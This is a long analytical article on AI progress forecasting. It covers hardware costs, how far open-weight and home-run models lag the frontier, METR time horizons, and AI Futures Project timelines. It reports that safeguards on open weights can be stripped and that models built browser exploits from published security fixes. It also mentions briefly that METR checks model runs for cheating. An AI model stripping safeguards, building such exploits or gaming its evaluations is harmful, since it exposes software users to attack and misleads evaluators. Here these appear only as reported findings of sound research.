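The first AGI could therefore be very expensive to run and still become affordable fairly soon. If the first system with the necessary abilities cost 100 times as much as a human worker, it would have to become 20 times cheaper to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times a worker's cost. That would take about 26 months if costs fell fourfold each year, or 14 months if they fell 13-fold.

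### Chip prices, memory and shortages

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, almost exactly matching the factor of 1.5 that Genewein and colleagues use. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. A worse shortage could push prices up. If the cost of a fixed level of performance falls fourfold a year, a one-off doubling in the price of computation would cancel about six months of that fall. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a shortage would have to triple the price of computation every year to stop the fall altogether. Shortages are therefore more likely to delay the spread of an ability than to prevent it.

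They could matter more for people who run models at home. The 49% figure is for data-centre chips, and gaming cards have improved much less in memory per dollar, which matters most for large models. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 in 2022 at $1,599 with 24 GB of memory, and the RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999 with 32 GB. Memory per dollar therefore rose only about 7%, though bandwidth per dollar rose about 40%. Shops can also charge well above the launch price when cards are scarce, and gaming cards compete with data-centre chips for memory from the same few manufacturers.

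At those launch prices, better hardware does little to help a home user run a bigger model. Most of the improvement has to come from developers building more capable models that fit in the same 32 GB.

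## Measurement: how long open and consumer-run models trail the frontier

To run a model independently, a user needs downloadable weights and a machine with enough memory to hold them. The machine can be much harder to get. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, came close to the best American models on some tests, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within two weeks. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 TB, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 graphics cards.

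Researchers measure the lag behind the frontier separately for open-weight models of any size and for models that fit on a machine an ordinary person might own.

### How to measure a lag

In April 2026, Moonshot released an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's ECI. That is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months before it, in August 2025, and scored 150.0. It is lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about five months before it, in November 2025, and scored 153.5.

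An open-weight model, K2.6, reached 150 about eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. But K2.6 was slightly better than GPT-5, so this figure overstates its lag. The closed frontier had passed K2.6's score by the time Gemini 3 Pro came out, so K2.6 was about five months behind when it appeared. The lag grows until a better open model is released, and by late May it was more than six months.

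The threshold-crossing method measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. A 2026 analysis applied the method to 17 benchmarks, setting a threshold at every 5% of the score on most of them. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those gaps lasted 4.3 months. The analysis measured about 110 gaps in total.

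The analysis dates each gap to the open model's release, so R1's 4.3 months count as the lag in January 2025. This definition is backward-looking because it measures the age of the abilities that today's open models have just matched. Nobody can yet measure the forward-looking lag, which is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model. If each gap were dated to the closed model's release instead, the latest figures would include only gaps that had already closed. Those gaps are the short ones, so the lag would seem to be shrinking even if it wasn't.

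Few benchmarks test every important model. If the first open model able to reach a threshold was never tested, the measured lag is too long. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge, for each threshold, whether a missing model would probably have reached it first, and they overruled it in some cases. The first model to cross a threshold is also often one that happened to score above its true ability. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to cross early by luck.

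Epoch AI instead takes the best open-weight model available on each day in a period and finds the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It then averages the daily gaps. To judge significance, it recalculates the ECI many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient enough that K2.6, which scored only 1.9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, probably counts as having caught up with it.

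### Months behind the closed frontier

Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. Its repeat measurement for January to May 2026 found a lag of four months, or 8 points (90% range 7 to 11). This is only weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the first average covers almost three years and the second covers five months.

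The two 2026 figures don't quite agree. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so a gap of 8 points is equivalent to about seven months of progress. Most of the difference comes from the lenient rule. If an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag rises from four months to six. Six months is the better figure for anyone who needs an open model that is as good as the closed one.

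Estimates of four or even six months may still be too low, because the ECI relies largely on public benchmarks. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available. Open-weight developers seem to train on public questions, or tune their models to them, more than the leading closed companies do. The closed companies also learn from many paying customers.

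Tests by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) illustrate the problem. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, with Claude Opus 4.8 and others.

| Benchmark | Task | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Yes | 91.4% | 90.9% |
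| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Yes | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | Yes | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | No | 41.7% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 looks as good as Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics but scores 19 points lower on CAISI's private programming test. This contrast is probably only partly due to the programming test being private. The mathematics test is too easy to separate the two models, and there is still a 12-point gap between them on SWE-bench Verified, which is public.

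Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it almost level with the frontier. On PortBench, CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and therefore about six months behind the frontier. In the spring, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

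Some errors exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep test questions private, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Developers of closed models have also had more access to a few of the private tests than developers of open models. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to FrontierMath problems, which may have helped its models cross thresholds early.

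Epoch AI found a similar lag on a newer test of a different ability, in which models answered questions about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

All of these comparisons use released models. They therefore understate how far open models trail the best model that exists whenever a company keeps its best model private for some months.

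### Cyber skills

Governments have measured the lag most carefully for hacking. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the lag is how long defenders have to prepare with the best closed models before attackers can freely use similar abilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the lag had shortened for cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, while GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty.

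The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. The network that AISI describes in most detail has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Long attacks are closer to what a real intruder does, but the simulated networks have no defenders fighting back, so neither test establishes how dangerous the models are in practice.

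Both open models in AISI's comparison were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched or approached. At list prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the weaker model.

Lyptus Research measures models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, and estimates that open models are 5.7 months behind closed ones. The Decoder reports that this length has been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that the best open models can complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

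AISI warned that its result didn't show how soon open models would match the next big improvement. That improvement had already come in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI put around seven months ahead of the previous trend on an index combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 partly caught up in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in Anthropic's tests, the model built working attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The lag was only about four months on that benchmark, compared with 6–7 months on Epoch AI's wider cyber index. The wider index is the better guide to general cyber skill, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, has a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of open ones. The Chrome result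 still matters, though, because a criminal needs only one kind of attack to work.

GLM-5.3 is already useful for some attacks. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed a single click from the victim.

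### Kimi K3 as a test case

Kimi K3 shows how much a lag depends on the test. Arena, a company that ranks models by asking people which answers they prefer, put it ahead of both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing the visible parts of websites, so it had no lag on that test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, at a 40% lower price.

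Government testers reached a very different conclusion a week later. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. It was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps, and it completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's engine, Kimi K3 never took control of the target program, while the best models succeeded in about 20.

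These results are compatible. People can easily see whether a web page looks good, so a developer can use examples and feedback to improve the pages a model makes. A 32-step attack fails if the model cannot get past one difficult step. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. That estimate is close to the lag for GLM-5.2 and is a more sensible summary than either extreme.

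### Whether new methods open the gap

The lag has varied over time. An early estimate by Epoch AI put open-weight models of any size 5 to 22 months behind the frontier, depending on the benchmark. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

One explanation is that the gap opens when a leading company finds a new method and closes when others learn to copy it. Reasoning models fit this explanation well. The ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A developer without the method would have fallen another 8 points behind every year, but other companies copied it within months.

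If this explanation is right, the lag at any moment depends heavily on how recently the leaders made a discovery. An average of four months could include periods when open models are almost level and periods when they are most of a year behind. For planning around the next breakthrough, the time followers need to copy a method would then be more useful than the average lag.

The evidence for a regular cycle is weak, though. Reasoning is the only clear example, and Mythos Preview may be a second if open models soon match it across all cyber skills. The growing gap on private benchmarks since R1 fits the pattern less well, because no single new method explains it. The leaders' larger computing budgets could also explain why it has slowly widened. The cyber gap narrowed over much of the same period, so open developers may simply have concentrated on programming and related skills.

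Months are also an awkward unit when progress speeds up, because the lag shrinks even if the difference in ability stays the same. When the frontier improves by 14 points a year, a model four months behind scores about 4.7 points lower. At 6 points a year, the same difference would have been a lag of more than nine months.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The first step was to decide which models fit. At 4 bits, a model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter once the extra scaling numbers are included. Epoch AI also allowed about 7 GB for the text in progress and 2 GB for other software:

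memory needed = parameters × 0.54 bytes + 7 GB + 2 GB

An RTX 5090 with 32 GB of memory then has about 23 GB left for parameters, enough for roughly 40 billion. The older RTX 4090, with 24 GB, could hold about 28 billion.

Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models under these limits and another through the scores of the best models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the lines, measured along the time axis.

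| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and GPQA Diamond, so the first three rows are not independent evidence. On LM Arena (now called Arena), which records people's preferences among answers, the small models were a year behind, but their ratings were rising faster, by about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

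One pair of models shows how such a lag is calculated. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% in July 2025, a little over seven months later. The difference is about two questions on a test of 198, so it is reasonable to treat the models as equal. Under a strict 75% threshold, however, EXAONE would not yet have caught up with o1, and the measured lag would be longer. By July the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4, had reached 87%.

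EXAONE also shows that the memory limit may leave too little room for long reasoning. The 7 GB set aside for text in progress holds about 8,000 tokens, but reasoning models often write 20,000 before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would take about 16 GB. EXAONE would then need more than 35 GB in total, too much for the card, and the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. Programmers can work around the problem by shrinking the memory that text takes up, but someone who wants to match o1 at home may have to accept shorter reasoning or a slower machine.

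In February 2026, Alibaba introduced Qwen 3.5 Flash, a service based on a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 144.9, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). This implies a lag of roughly 10 to 12 months, at the upper end of the 2025 estimate. One model can't establish a trend, and its score is uncertain (90% range 141 to 151). The score is also for the version on Alibaba's servers, which may run at higher precision than a home user could run.

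More surprisingly, the small model scores only slightly below much larger open ones. Kimi K2.5, which came out a month earlier and has about a trillion parameters, is thirty times larger but scored only about 3 points higher, at 148.2. That gap equals roughly three months of progress at the frontier. The real gap is probably larger, because small models remember fewer facts and, as Epoch AI notes, their developers are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

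The loss of knowledge is clearer in models small enough for a phone. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, has 4.2 billion parameters and takes up about 2.3 GB at 4 bits. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60% Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored ten months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where Claude 3 Opus had scored 70% in February 2024, so on that test it was at least 17 months behind. Tuning may also explain part of its strong science result, so a lag of well over a year seems more realistic for general use.

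Expensive laptops fall between gaming cards and servers. The largest MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open-weight model it could run went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026). The index doesn't measure ratios, so the scores don't support the article's description of this as a 4.7-fold rise in intelligence. Because the memory limit hardly changed, nearly all of the improvement must have come from better models and better compression. The 2026 winner, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only because a programmer stored many of its parameters in about 2 bits each.

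### Forecasts for home computers

Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027, and calls this prediction conservative. It would be a new, more efficient model, since GLM 5.2 itself will never fit on the card. CAISI judged GLM 5.2 equal to a closed model from December 2025, so Osman expects the card to be about two years behind the frontier. That is twice the lag that Qwen 3.5 Flash suggests.

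The ECI scores support Osman's description of the forecast. Yi-34B, one of the best models of its size in November 2023, scored 117.4. Twenty-eight months later, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 27.5 points higher, a gain of about 12 points a year. At that rate, a card-sized model would reach GPT-5.2's score of 153.7 around the end of 2026, a year before Osman's date. It would reach Fable 5's score of 162 in the summer of 2027.

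Saagar Pateder forecasts in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that a device with 16 GB of memory, such as an ordinary $1,000 laptop, will run a model at Fable 5's level by early 2029. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so the lag would be a little over two and a half years.

Pateder considers trends in Artificial Analysis index scores for the frontier, the best open-weight models, and the best models small enough to fit in a given amount of memory. He assumes that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier on benchmarks. He then forecasts when the trend for small models will reach Fable 5's score. He leaves out any improvement in laptops, so a $1,000 machine with more memory would make the date earlier.

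By the memory formula for gaming cards, a 16 GB device has room for about 12 billion parameters, and fewer after subtracting the memory used by the operating system. Two versions of Google's Gemma 2, released together in 2024, give an estimate of how much later a model that size should arrive than one with 40 billion. The version with 9 billion parameters scored about 3.5 ECI points less than the one with 27 billion, which is less than four months of progress at 12 points a year. Simple extrapolation would therefore put a Fable 5-level model on a cheap laptop around the end of 2027, more than a year before Pateder's date.

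There are good reasons to prefer the later date. Part of the small models' rapid improvement came from training them to reason, which is a one-time gain. A 12-billion-parameter model also has little room for facts, and an index that includes GPQA Diamond directly tests factual knowledge. Pateder himself expects small models to take another 6 to 12 months to perform equally well in real work after they match benchmark scores, which means late 2029 or early 2030.

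The wait may not matter to many people. Pateder often asks Claude about cooking, fitness and cars, and hasn't noticed the answers improve much since Opus 4.7. But if the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best models of early 2029 will be about as far ahead of Fable 5 as Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-4.

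## Forecasts built from trends and models

To get a date for AGI from a trend in AI ability, a forecaster must also decide what level of ability would be enough and how fast ability will improve until then. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) called them the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, but by August the group preferred a different measure.

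### How METR measures time horizons

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and defines a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model then attempts each task six times, and staff check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens.

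METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

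A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives some of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

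| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The enlarged set of tasks gives a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but a shorter one if the trend starts later: 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

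The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The change of tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR also had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This suggests the model was near or past that limit. Even a 16-hour horizon would be three times Opus 4.5's less than five months later, about as fast as the trend since 2024. The trend seems to have continued, but METR's tasks had become too easy to measure it well.

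### Which horizon would be enough

It is much harder to say what horizon a model would need to replace a company's programmers. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI do every eight-hour job. It bases its task lengths on the times of people new to the task, and an employee who knows the company's code could often finish sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test.

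Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is growing. Using data OpenAI published on the research tasks its own staff give to AI, he reports that the 80% horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, but the data cover the kind of work that the forecasts are about.

Even forecasters who work together disagree widely about the required horizon. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought an 80% horizon of one year of human work would be enough for an Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI for coding. His colleague Eli Lifland estimated 125 years. Lifland explained in a discussion at the AI Futures Project that he thinks the AI would have to be more reliable, and that he and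 Kokotajlo count teamwork differently. If 125 engineers spend a year building a product, one could call that a one-year task or a 125-year task.

The next table extends METR's trend from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Required 50% horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | July 2028 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
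| One year | June 2030 | December 2028 | December 2027 |
| 125 years | March 2034 | June 2031 | September 2029 |

The same measurements can therefore support any date from early 2027 to 2034. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would make all the dates later. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the delay would be two doublings, or six to 13 months.

The table also assumes a constant doubling time, which may be wrong. A system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches one. The AI Futures Project therefore expects horizons to double faster as AI approaches full automation. Lifland calculated in April that raising the required horizon from one year to 125 would delay the Automated Coder by 14 months in the group's model, from October 2028 to December 2029. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months,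 the delay would have been 31 months. But forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and METR's data don't settle the question.

### The AI Futures Model's three anchors

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August version of the AI Futures Model. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. The original version based this estimate only on time horizons. The August version also uses the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. Lifland and colleagues call these three measures anchors.

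For time horizons and revenue, the method is as follows:

1. Estimate how the measure rises with effective compute.
2. Choose the value it would have when the Automated Coder arrives.
3. Work out how much effective compute corresponds to that value.
4. Simulate the growth of effective compute until it reaches that amount.

The simulation includes growth in chips and research staff, and the help researchers get from AI. As AI improves, effective compute grows faster, so the last few steps toward automation take less time than a straight-line projection would suggest. The simulation converts effective compute into ECI points, which start at 161 in August and rise by 15 a year.

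Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. Anthropic's revenue has risen tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. Readers of the update at the AI Futures Project objected that revenue could rise without any gain in ability, because more companies try AI or because AI suppliers finance their own customers. Competition could also hold revenue down while ability rises. These are good reasons not to rely on revenue alone. Still, if revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year, a tenfold error in the required revenue would move the forecast date by only 14 to 17 months.

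The authors give coding uplift the most weight, partly because they have a much clearer idea of what value would be enough. Their model already included estimates of how much AI speeds up coding at each level of ability. They now adjust those estimates to match the present uplift and its growth rate, then calculate when AI could do all of a company's coding.

### The uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also provide a simpler version that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the useful part is the uplift minus 1. If that gain doubles at a constant rate,

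months to Automated Coder = d × log2((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where u is the uplift now, U is the uplift required, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

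The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |
| Required uplift 10 | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
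| Required uplift 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters least. Raising it from 20 to 32 (the median in the full model) adds less than one doubling, while Kokotajlo's and Lifland's required time horizons differ by seven doublings. This is the best argument for using uplift instead of horizons.

Present uplift has the largest effect on the forecast when varied within the range of published evidence, but that evidence is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, which is probably too high. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgement Kokotajlo takes seriously, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

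The formula puts uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2 more than two doublings apart, a difference of almost a year, because the first is a gain of 4% and the second a gain of 20%. When uplift is close to 1, even a careful experiment may be too imprecise to use in the formula.

The doubling time is also hard to measure. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. But the two survey figures are only roughly comparable, because the earlier one is the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

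Kokotajlo argues that exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time if the degree of exaggeration stayed the same. For example, if staff always reported three times the true gain, the real gains would have been about 8% and 100%, which is still a 12-fold rise. He chose five months anyway, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

One reader raised a more basic objection, asking why a large speed-up would mean that a company no longer needed programmers. If the AI's share of the work took no time, programmers who were 20 times faster would still be doing 5% of their former work. The company could fire them only if AI could also do that 5%, which may include deciding what to build or noticing that the AI has misunderstood. The reply was that AI has been taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how much work is left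 to automate.

Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, also worries that AI's poor judgement and untrustworthy behaviour could start to limit its usefulness more than gaps in its technical skill do. If developers improve judgement and trustworthiness more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend would slow before reaching 20.

The full model gives a median date seven months earlier than the simple formula, even though the required uplift is higher. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift anchor gives a median of October 2027 for an Automated Coder, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to figures that a reader copied from the model's website. In the full model, AI speeds up research, and the gain from AI doubles faster as AI takes over more kinds of coding.

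All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and all three depend on the same simulation of effective compute. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his uplift inputs.

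### From automated coding to AGI

An Automated Coder would fall short of AGI. The next milestone in the model is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research as a whole. TED-AI, the group's closest equivalent to AGI, comes after that, followed by superintelligence.

Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose which experiments are worth running, an ability called research taste. In the model, the speed of progress after the Automated Coder depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's median for that rate is 3.0, compared with 2.1 for Lifland in April. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's version of the model increases the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

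Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3 in August because of unpublished work by P-Zero Research. The preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 5 is as good as human experts at choosing research directions on tasks whose results can be checked. This evidence is useful, but the hardest research choices often involve work whose value takes years to become clear.

Unlike earlier versions, the August version includes the time needed to train a new model with each better algorithm, which makes very fast progress less likely. But the simulation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, so Lifland adjusts his own forecast to allow for it.

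Halstead makes two corrections. In each simulated future, he randomly caps the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or sets no cap. He also gives a 25% chance that unknown delays would make this stage last at least six months.

### What the three authors expect

Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's result for the Automated Coder, but he moves it one month earlier because AI progress has stayed fairly close to the pace described in *AI 2027*. In August his median for TED-AI was November 2028, and he gave it a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

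Lifland expects the Automated Coder later than the model does. His median was mid-2030 in April, two years after Kokotajlo's, and the group's forecasts became only slightly earlier in August. An older model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland suspected it had undiscovered mistakes and chose 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked better. He trusts the new model more but makes the same kind of adjustment. He also thinks a shortage of good training data could slow progress, while the model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms.

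Halstead thinks the main problem is overconfidence. His estimate from the model was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, mostly to allow for things nobody has thought of.

The forecasts all assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed it down, AGI would arrive later than even a perfect model predicted. Estimating when AGI will actually arrive requires a separate forecast of whether they will slow it down.

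### The November update

The August forecasts were out of date within three months. In November, the group forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and its members gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

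METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without that help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. The acceleration surprised several forecasters. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

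The study is probably the best evidence yet that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR also notes that the index covers easily checked tasks, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of rapid progress, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion.

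In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Putting 12 into the uplift formula, with Kokotajlo's other inputs, gives a date of February 2027 for an Automated Coder, about four months after the polls. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

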